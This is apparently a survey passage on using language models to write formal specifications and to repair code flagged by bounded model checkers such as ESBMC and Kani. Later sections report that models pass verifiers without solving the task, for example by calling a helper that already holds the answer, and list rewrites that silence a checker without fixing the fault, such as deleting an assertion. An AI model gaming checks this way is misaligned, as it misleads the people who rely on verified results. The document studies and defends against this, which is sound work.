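Wang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *KaPilot*, had language models write contracts for Rust functions marked "unsafe", for which the compiler doesn't guarantee memory safety. The model that writes a contract never receives the function's code and works instead from a list of safety requirements that another model condenses from the documentation. The team withheld the code because they believed a model that saw it would describe what the function does, including its faults.

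KaPilot then checks the contract with Kani. If the check passes, KaPilot adds the postcondition "false" and runs Kani again. If this second check also passes, the first result was vacuous.

This probe caught a mistake in a contract for a function that joins a list of equal-sized arrays into one list. The documentation implies that if the elements take up no memory, the total length must not overflow. The model instead required both that the elements take up no memory and that the length not overflow. For ordinary elements, which take up memory, this precondition is always false, so Kani had no inputs to check. After the probe exposed the problem, the model corrected the condition.

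The main test used 54 functions from the Rust standard library for which experts had already written contracts. Two of the researchers compared the generated contracts with the expert ones. A generated contract counted as good if it passed in Kani, allowed at least the same inputs as the expert contract and guaranteed at least as much about the result. With GPT-5, 31 contracts were good, 17 passed but were incomplete or vacuous, and 6 failed. Two other models from 2025 gave similar results, with about a third of the passing contracts falling short. One such contract specified that a returned pointer was not null but not that it had the requested address.

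For comparison, the team adapted AutoSpec, an earlier system that writes contracts from the code. Of the 40 AutoSpec contracts that passed, 17 were good. The two systems differ in other ways, so access to the code may explain only part of the gap.

### Do generated rules match the requirements?

A more direct test is to give a language model a faulty program and a correct description of what the program should do. If the model writes a rule that follows the description, the program should fail the check.

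Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, did this with small C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 of them correct and 903 that gave wrong answers. Each model received the contest problem and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met it. Frama-C doesn't unroll loops to a fixed depth as CBMC does, but with either tool one still has to ask whether the rule is right.

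Some wrong programs passed, and the team sorted them into two groups. In the "misled" cases, the specification described the program's faulty behaviour as correct. In the "weak" cases, it was too vague to exclude the fault.

| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | Misled | Weak | Wrong programs that failed under a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
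| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 48 | 35 | 222 |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 27 | 6 | 235 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 36 | 33 | 219 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Most of the others also failed, but for unrelated reasons, such as a syntax error or a specification that was wrong in some other way.

With GPT-5.5, about one in five passes went to a wrong program, and with GPT-5.4-mini more than half did. These shares depend on the mix of programs, and the test included almost twice as many wrong programs as correct ones. The team ran the models with their reasoning mode off, so the results may understate the models' ability. The labels are approximate, since they come from running up to 40 test cases per program and agreed only moderately with human judgment.

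For correct programs, the specifications passed most often when the models saw only the code. Across the three models, 341 of 1,500 specifications passed with the code alone, 277 with the code and the description, and 139 with the description and only the function's name, inputs and output type.

A high pass rate can be a sign that the specifications merely repeat the code. For example, one contest problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure and defines each figure by adding a border to the previous one. The program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 received the description, it defined the number step by step, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the formula gives the same result. When it received only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately, as it would have even if the formula had been wrong.

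The team also tried a two-stage method. The model first works out the expected behaviour from the description alone, then writes and revises the specification with the code in view. A second model decides when to stop, and it may accept a specification that the program fails. Across the three models, the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%. But for GPT-5.5, the revision stage reduced the number of these programs from 256 to 251, perhaps because some revisions brought the specification closer to what the faulty code does.

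### From plain language to temporal logic

According to Wang, Chen and colleagues, most research on turning plain-language requirements into formal ones has focused on temporal logic. The formulas are short, but ordinary language is often ambiguous about time.

For example, "never send after closing" could mean either of these:

- G (closed → ¬send): the program never sends while the session is closed.
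- G (closed → G ¬send): once the session has closed, the program never sends again.

The two formulas are equivalent in the session program because nothing reopens a session. If a later version allowed reopening, a run that closes, reopens and then sends would satisfy the first formula and violate the second.

"Don't send until the user has logged in" is harder still to translate. A direct translation is ¬send U login. A program that waits forever for a login without sending violates this formula, but most people would say that the program obeys the sentence. The formula (¬send U login) ∨ G ¬send allows such a program.

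If a translator produces only one formula, the user doesn't see these choices. A solver could instead look for a short run that satisfies one candidate formula but not another, and the user could say whether that run should be allowed. Wang, Chen and colleagues cite nl2spec, an interactive translator from 2023.

Some methods, unlike CBMC and Kani, also require a separate model of the program. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, asked language models to translate 400 Python programs into TLA+, a language based on temporal logic. The best of them, DeepSeek-V3, produced models that the checker could run for 66% of the programs within three attempts. On average, these models reproduced only about half of the states in a reference model, though newer language models may do better. A rule proved about an inaccurate model may not hold for the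 program.

### When one model writes both the code and the rule

Suppose a user asks for a program that sends at most 256 messages per session. A language model takes this to mean that the program must mark the session as closed after the 256th message. It writes the session program, along with the rule

G ((n = 255 ∧ send) → X closed).

The program obeys this rule at every depth, and a tool can prove it by induction. The rule isn't vacuous, since some runs do reach the 256th send. The check would also catch a fault planted by deleting the line that sets the mark. Yet the program sends a 257th message. Probes and planted faults can show whether a rule is able to fail, but not whether it is the rule the user wanted.

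Withholding the code, as KaPilot does, stops a model from copying the program's faults into the rule. It doesn't help if the model misreads the request in the same way when writing the code and the rule. A different model might read the request differently, but if the request is ambiguous, both may choose the same wrong meaning.

Evidence from outside the model is more useful. Kolyakov and colleagues suggest comparing rules with independently written requirements and the project's past faults, as well as planted faults. Examples with known answers can also help. In the session program, one example in which the 257th attempt to send must fail would expose the misunderstanding.

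The user can also read the rule. The median harness is seven lines long, so this takes far less time than reading the program, and the person who made the request is best placed to notice that the rule doesn't cover a 257th message. Reading is less reliable for finding slips such as the missing brackets in s2n-tls, which planting faults is more likely to reveal.

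## Bounded checks on code written by language models: surveys and repair loops

Nobody can write and read a separate rule for each of 100,000 programs, so large studies of model-written code use the rules built into the checker, such as "no access outside an array" and "no arithmetic overflow". Some studies count how many programs break these rules. Others send each violation back to a language model to repair the program, and accept the new version once it passes the check.

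### FormAI and FormAI-v2

The first large survey was FormAI, the 2023 dataset of 112,000 C programs written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo that also exposed bugs in ESBMC. ESBMC checked each program for up to 30 seconds, with a bound of one pass per loop, and found violations in 51%. In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) later wrote that this bound could give a "false impression", because a program that first fails on the second pass of a loop is still reported as "successful".

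Tihanyi and colleagues' own dataset, FormAI-v2, has 331,000 programs written by nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Falcon-180B. Each prompt combined one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "relaxed", and asked for at least 50 lines. They kept only programs that compiled and removed near-duplicates, which left 310,531. They then ran ESBMC's k-induction mode for up to 500 seconds per program with no limit on k, so "successful" now meant a proof for every depth.

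ESBMC found a violation in 192,757 programs (62%) and proved 25,674 (8%) free of the faults it checks for. It timed out on 27% and stopped with an error on about 3%. If the counterexamples are genuine, at least 62% of all the programs are faulty, as are 88% of those with a definite verdict.

Many of these faults appear only with unusual input. When asked for a program that adds two numbers, GPT-4 wrote one whose sum overflows if the user types large enough values, and ESBMC also reported two unsafe calls to the input function `scanf`. When asked for a secure version, GPT-4 only added a test for non-integer input and left all three faults in place. Across the dataset, null pointers account for 38% of the violations and `scanf` for 28%. Human programmers didn't attempt the same tasks, so the survey can't show whether the models did worse than people.

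Timeouts also affect how the models compare. ESBMC flagged 57% of GPT-4o-mini's programs and 67% of Gemma-7B's. But it timed out on 37% of GPT-4o-mini's programs, which were the longest on average, and on 16% of Gemma-7B's. Among programs with a definite verdict, 93% of GPT-4o-mini's had violations, the highest share of all nine models, compared with 85% of Gemma-7B's.

To choose their settings, Tihanyi and colleagues first ran ESBMC on a sample of 1,000 programs in many different ways:

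| Passes per loop | Time limit | Violation found | No violation found | Timed out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 399 | 527 | 61 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 s | 272 | 433 | 281 | 14 |
| 10 | 1 s | 79 | 224 | 684 | 13 |
| 1 | 1,000 s | 428 | 538 | 21 | 13 |
| 3 | 1,000 s | 390 | 495 | 94 | 21 |
| No limit (k-induction) | 300 s | 491 | 471 | 25 | 13 |

Raising the bound from one pass to three reduced the number of flagged programs, even with 1,000 seconds per program, because more checks failed to finish. With unlimited time, a higher bound could only add violations. With k-induction, ESBMC flagged 491 programs, so at least 63 of them had no reported violation at a bound of one. The sample isn't typical of the full dataset, in which ESBMC proved a much smaller share of programs, so the differences between settings matter more than the absolute counts.

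### VulBench-CPP

Mahmud and colleagues also compared code written by models with code written by people. Their benchmark, VulBench-CPP, contains 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks. Contestants wrote 1,695 of the programs, all of which were accepted solutions. Three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, wrote the other 7,223. None of these models or the nine in FormAI-v2 is a current frontier model, so the fault rates may not apply to the code that people generate today.

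Mahmud and colleagues ran each task's public tests, then repeated them with sanitizers. They applied two static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code. Finally, they ran ESBMC with ten passes per loop and a 60-second limit. They turned on the check for arithmetic overflow and turned off unwinding assertions and the check for division by zero.

At first, ESBMC couldn't parse 5,039 of the programs, including 90% of the human ones. The main cause was a single line, common in contest code, that includes the whole C++ standard library at once and conflicts with ESBMC's own models of the library. Mahmud and colleagues replaced this line and made two other small edits that don't change what the programs do. ESBMC then gave the verdicts mentioned earlier, listed here in full:

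| Verdict | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Violation found | 2,058 | 23% |
| Silent up to ten passes | 1,501 | 17% |
| Timed out | 3,036 | 34% |
| Could not parse | 2,315 | 26% |
| Error | 8 | 0.1% |

Only 40% of the programs received either a violation or a silent result. That share differed between the models and the human contestants, which matters for any comparison:

| Source | Sanitizer found a fault (of compiled programs) | ESBMC gave a definite verdict (of all programs) | ESBMC found a violation (of definite verdicts) |
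|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.6% | 33% | 52% |
| Llama | 9.6% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen | 9.8% | 34% | 65% |
| All three models | 9.3% | 35% | 57% |
| People | 2.6% | 59% | 60% |

### Why the two methods disagree about people and models

The sanitizers found faults much more often in model-written programs than in human-written ones, while ESBMC found violations slightly less often. Both differences remained in a statistical model that accounted for several programs sharing a task. Model-written programs had 0.75 times the odds of an ESBMC violation. They had 2.15 times the odds of a sanitizer fault, after also adjusting for how many tests they passed.

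Much of the disagreement probably arises because the tools consider different inputs. A sanitizer detects a fault only if one of the public tests triggers it, and those tests respect the limits in the task. ESBMC allows any input, so it can flag a program for failing on a number that the task rules out. Arithmetic overflow, which often needs an extreme input, appears in 1,261 of the 2,058 programs with violations.

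In one of Gemma's programs, for example, ESBMC found that n − 1 overflows if the input n is −2,147,483,648, a value that no test contains. In standard C++, the program would stop before the subtraction, because it first creates a list of n numbers and the library raises an error for a negative n. This counterexample therefore seems to depend on ESBMC's simplified model of the library.

ESBMC also reached a definite verdict for 59% of the human-written programs but only 35% of the model-written ones, and nobody knows what the verdicts on the rest would have been. Mahmud and colleagues therefore treat the ESBMC comparison as descriptive.

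In the sanitizer comparison, the contest had already accepted every human solution. Of the programs that ran at least one test, 75% of the human ones passed all their tests, compared with 19% of the model-written ones. Among programs that passed everything, the sanitizers found faults in 27 of 748 human programs (3.6%) and 14 of 764 model-written ones (1.8%), reversing the overall order. This suggests that the models' higher overall fault rate has a lot to do with how often they get the task wrong. It isn't evidence that the models write safer code, because only a small share of their solutions passed everything, and those probably come from easier tasks.

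### Faulty programs with a silent result

The sanitizers confirmed a run-time fault in 657 programs. ESBMC found a violation in 120 of these and gave a silent result for 99. It timed out on 290, couldn't parse 145 and stopped with an error on 3. So ESBMC gave a definite verdict on 219 of the faulty programs, and 45% of those verdicts were silent results.

With these settings, programs in which ESBMC reported no violation were no less likely to show a fault in the tests than programs it flagged. ESBMC reported no violation in 882 programs that ran at least one test, and the sanitizers found a fault in 99 of them (11%). They found a fault in 120 of the 1,280 programs that ESBMC flagged (9%).

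Some of the 99 may contain a division by zero, which ESBMC wasn't checking for, but the sanitizers found that fault in only about 25 programs altogether. Others have faults beyond the bound. One program by Gemma repeatedly subtracts from n its smallest divisor above 1 and counts the passes in a 32-bit integer. If n is ten billion, each pass subtracts 2, so the loop needs five billion passes and the counter overflows after about two billion. ESBMC checked ten passes and reported success, while the sanitizer detected the overflow on three of the eight tests.

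When Mahmud and colleagues doubled the bound to 20 and the time limit to 120 seconds on the unedited programs, the number of violations found fell from 1,103 to 832 because fewer checks finished. Even two runs with identical settings gave different results for 537 programs, since timeouts depend on how busy the computer is.

### Rules about the order of events

These surveys cover memory and arithmetic, not rules such as "never send when closed". A program that sends to a closed session would pass all their checks if it didn't overflow a signed integer or misuse memory. BMC-Agent checked for wrong call order in VibeOS, but Sun and colleagues did not confirm any faults of that kind.

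Shivaji and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 coordinate ESBMC with other tools, including a run-time monitor that recorded the order in which threads took locks. On 23 short Python programs, the system found every planted fault, including deadlocks. However, the researchers designed the programs themselves, and they call the method bug hunting rather than verification because the language model may mistranslate the programs into C.

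*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros et al., 2026) uses language models to produce machine-checked proofs of safety and liveness properties for designs in TLA+. It notes that TLA+ cannot detect when a program departs from its design. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what AI agents may do, but it covers the agents' behaviour rather than the code they write. There still seems to be no published estimate of how often model-written programs break rules about the order of events.

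### The repair loop of ESBMC-AI

A counterexample can help a language model as well as a person. ESBMC-AI, which Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues present in *A New Era in Software Security*, uses it in a loop:

1. ESBMC checks a C program for up to ten seconds, with one pass per loop and unwinding assertions off.
2. If it finds a violation, ESBMC-AI puts the code, the type of fault, the line number and the failing run into a prompt that experts have written for that type of fault.
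3. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiment, rewrites the program.
4. ESBMC checks the new version with the same settings. If a violation remains, the loop can continue.

The ten-second limit makes the tool fast enough to use while somebody is writing code. For the experiment, Tihanyi and colleagues took 50,000 FormAI programs, of which ESBMC had flagged 31,801. They selected 1,337 repairs across eight common types of fault, and at least three people reviewed each one. These are the results after one round of repair:

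| Type of fault | Repairs reviewed | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array index below the lower bound | 182 | 174 | 96% |
| Unsafe use of `fscanf` | 241 | 220 | 91% |
| Unsafe use of `scanf` | 175 | 160 | 91% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 86% |
| Null pointer | 229 | 184 | 80% |
| Overflow in addition | 73 | 52 | 71% |
| Memory not released | 187 | 91 | 49% |
| Array index above the upper bound | 117 | 48 | 41% |
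| Total | 1,337 | 1,044 | 78% |

An earlier version of the paper, by Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues (2024), reports that language models repaired about 31–37% of faults without ESBMC's output and 80–90% with it. In one example, a function named MD5 multiplies two numbers and overflows. Because MD5 is also the name of an outdated method for hashing passwords, the model kept criticising the program's password security and missed the overflow in ten attempts. With ESBMC's counterexample, it fixed the right line.

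To repair array indexes above the upper bound, the language models often just added 1 to a limit. In one case, ESBMC first checked that an index was below 80. After the repair, it checked that the index was below 81, but the program could still violate that condition, so the repair failed the second check.

Fixing one fault can also expose another. In the expression (A + B) × 1000, a repair may stop the addition from overflowing, but the multiplication can still overflow. A second round of repair raised the success rate for addition overflows from about 70% to 88%.

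The weakness is the bound in step 4, the same one-pass bound that made many FormAI programs look safer than they were. A repair that moves a fault to the second pass of a loop would pass ESBMC's check. The human reviewers in this experiment might have caught such repairs, but a developer who uses the tool to save time may not review them. Tihanyi and colleagues warn that a repair may miss the underlying fault or add a new one.

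### Later repair loops

The same approach works in hardware design. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) describes a planted fault in a RISC-V processor that a language model couldn't repair from the code alone. When the researchers added one failed assertion to the prompt, the model found and fixed the fault without being told where to look.

*Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) combines compiler messages with two analysis tools, CodeQL and KLEE. KLEE explores program paths with symbolic inputs, much as a bounded model checker does. On 5,000 C tasks, the share of programs with security defects fell from 49% to 19% for CodeLlama 7B and from 35% to 15% for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, both small, old models. CodeQL reported 84% fewer errors in CodeLlama's programs, but it had also supplied feedback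 for the repairs, so this figure partly reflects how well the model learned to pass CodeQL's checks.

Repair loops look less effective when separate tests judge the results. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) evaluates model-written web applications with one set of tests for whether they work and another for whether known attacks succeed. Repeated rounds of repair produced more programs that were both secure and correct than a single repair did, but only in some settings. The benefits were clearer for single files than for whole projects. According to the paper, a repair can also remove the reported problem while breaking something else.

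In *Proof2Silicon* (2025), reinforcement learning trains a small model to rewrite repair prompts for a larger one, using error messages from the Dafny verifier. On 100 tasks, feedback from the verifier raised the success rate from 23% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 29% to 55% for Gemini 2 Flash. Dafny's proofs have no depth limit, so they rule out violations of the specification that a bounded check could miss, but the specification itself may be too weak.

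### Training with a verifier's feedback

A developer can also use the verifier's result as a reward when training the model that writes the code. No published work seems to have done this with counterexamples from a bounded model checker. Shivaji and colleagues trained a version of DeepSeek Coder on examples that ESBMC had checked, but to recognise faults rather than to write programs.

Experiments with other verifiers show that a model can pass verification without writing the intended algorithm. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to earn the full reward this way. Some specifications put too few constraints on the result. Others came with a helper function that already contained the answer, and the model called it. The verifier was right to accept these programs because they satisfied the specifications. The researchers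 proposed removing such tasks from the training data.

*SpecRL* (2026) addresses the same problem for a model that writes specifications for existing Dafny programs. The reward depends on how many wrong results the specification rules out, because rewarding every verified specification would encourage vague ones, which are easy to verify.

With a bounded check, the reward would sometimes be wrong, because a program with a fault beyond the bound would earn as much as a sound one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies this problem outside model checking. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model against verifiers deliberately weakened to accept too much, and also scored every answer with an exact verifier. For one weakened verifier, the model's true score was lower than that of a model trained on exact rewards in every repetition, though the difference wasn't always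 statistically significant. Training against another lenient verifier did even more damage. Bounded checks are lenient in a similar way, so training on them could plausibly teach a model to write faults that appear only beyond the bound.

### How a rewrite can pass without being right

Suppose a repair loop checks the session program with a bound of 300 passes. The solver finds the illegal 257th send, and the loop asks a language model for a new version. Any of these rewrites would make the violation disappear:

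| Rewrite | Result at 300 passes | Is the program right? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the closed mark before each send | Silent | Yes |
| Remove the call that sends a message | Silent | No, it no longer sends anything |
| Make the counter n 16 bits wide | Silent | No, send 65,537 breaks the rule |
| Delete the monitor's assertion | Silent | No, the fault is still there |
| Add a line that the checker can't parse | No verdict | No, the fault is still there |

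Widening the counter is the most tempting of the bad repairs, because the counterexample shows n wrapping from 255 to 0 and a wider integer is a standard remedy for overflow. But n keeps growing in the session program, so a wider counter only delays the fault. It also changes the point at which the session closes, which may break something else. In one of ESBMC-AI's examples, the square of 456,533 didn't fit into 32 bits, and GPT-3.5 switched to a 64-bit type. That repair was correct because the program computes the same few numbers every time.

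This can happen without any intent to cheat. The loop requests changes until the checker stops reporting the violation, whether the last change removed the fault or only moved it outside what the checker examines. A loop that only searches the output for the word "failed" would even accept a version that the checker can't parse.

More attempts make acceptance more likely but don't solve this problem. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, model a repair loop as four stages, from generating code to solving the formula. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, the loop needs 4/δ attempts on average, or eight if δ is one half. As long as δ is above zero, the loop almost surely reaches "verified" eventually, and it did in all of the more than 90,000 runs they simulated. A real model may have no chance of repairing some faults, in which case the theorem doesn't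 apply.

The theorem concerns acceptance, not correctness. Suppose each attempt independently produces a sound program with probability c and a faulty program that passes the check with probability w. The loop stops at the first program that passes, so the share of accepted programs that are faulty is

w / (c + w).

If c is 40% and w is 10%, one in five accepted programs is faulty. For a harder fault, c might fall to 5% while w stays at 10%, and two in three accepted programs would then be faulty. Allowing more attempts doesn't change these proportions. A repair that took many attempts deserves more suspicion, because c may be small.

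### A thousand programs

To see how repair can affect a whole collection of programs, suppose a language model writes 1,000 programs, of which 600 have no faults, 300 have a fault within the bound and 100 have faults only beyond it. A bounded check flags the 300 and finds no fault in the other 700.

The 300 can be discarded or sent through a repair loop until they all pass. Suppose 240 of the repairs are right and 60 only move the fault beyond the bound, the one-in-five rate from the calculation above.

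| | Before the check | After filtering | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs kept | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Sound | 600 | 600 | 840 |
| Faulty | 400 | 100 | 160 |
| Share faulty | 40% | 14% | 16% |

Both options are a large improvement on the original 40%. Repair gives the user 240 more sound programs than filtering, but each program that passes is slightly more likely to be faulty. The check can't reveal this difference, because every remaining program passes it in both cases.

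After filtering, one program in seven is faulty. Adding 300 repaired programs raises that share if more than one in seven of them is faulty, which means 43 or more. If only 30 were faulty, the overall share would fall to 13%, and repair would be better on both counts.

Measured values for these numbers are hard to find. In VulBench-CPP, 11% of silent results came from programs with a fault that a few public tests could trigger, so a residue of 14% is plausible for code of that kind. Nobody seems to have measured how many accepted repairs only move a fault deeper.

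### Catching bad repairs

One defence is to check the accepted programs again with a larger bound that the loop never used. In the invented example, suppose this check exposes 50 of the 60 relocated faults and 20 of the 100 original deep ones. Rejecting those 70 programs leaves 930, of which 90 are faulty, or just under 10%. The result of this check shouldn't go back to the model, because its repairs may then move faults beyond the larger bound too.

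The larger bound also needs more time. In the sample of 1,000 FormAI-v2 programs, with two passes per loop, ESBMC flagged 330 programs with a limit of 10 seconds per program, 393 with 100 seconds and 407 with 1,000 seconds. A final check happens only once per program, so it can take much longer than the checks inside the repair loop. A program whose final check times out hasn't passed.

Run-time tests can catch missing behaviour and some deep faults. A test that sends 256 messages and then checks that the session is closed would reject the version that never sends and the one with the wider counter. Tests with sanitizers also caught the fault in Gemma's counting program after about two billion passes, far beyond any practical bound. Some of the tests should be new to the model, for the same reason that the final bound should be new.

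Tihanyi and colleagues also compare code length and the number of branches before and after a repair. Repairs of unsafe `fscanf` calls added about one branch on average, as expected from an extra check. A sharp drop in either number could mean that the model deleted part of the program. The comparison provides only a warning sign, since a change such as widening a counter affects neither number.

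The strongest defence against a relocated fault is to accept a repair only if the tool proves that the property holds at every depth. The loop would then accept the version of the session program that checks the mark before each send and reject the one with the 16-bit counter, for which no valid proof exists. But it would also reject many correct programs because the tool can't find a proof in time. In FormAI-v2, ESBMC found neither a violation nor a proof for about 30% of the programs.

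A proof doesn't help if the rewrite has removed behaviour or weakened the rule. For example, a version that never sends a message obeys "never send when closed" at every depth. The rule, the monitor and the harness should be in files that the model can't change. The harness should also include a probe that makes the solver search for a run in which the session sends 256 messages and closes. If the solver proves that no such run exists, the loop should reject the repair, even though no run breaks the rule.
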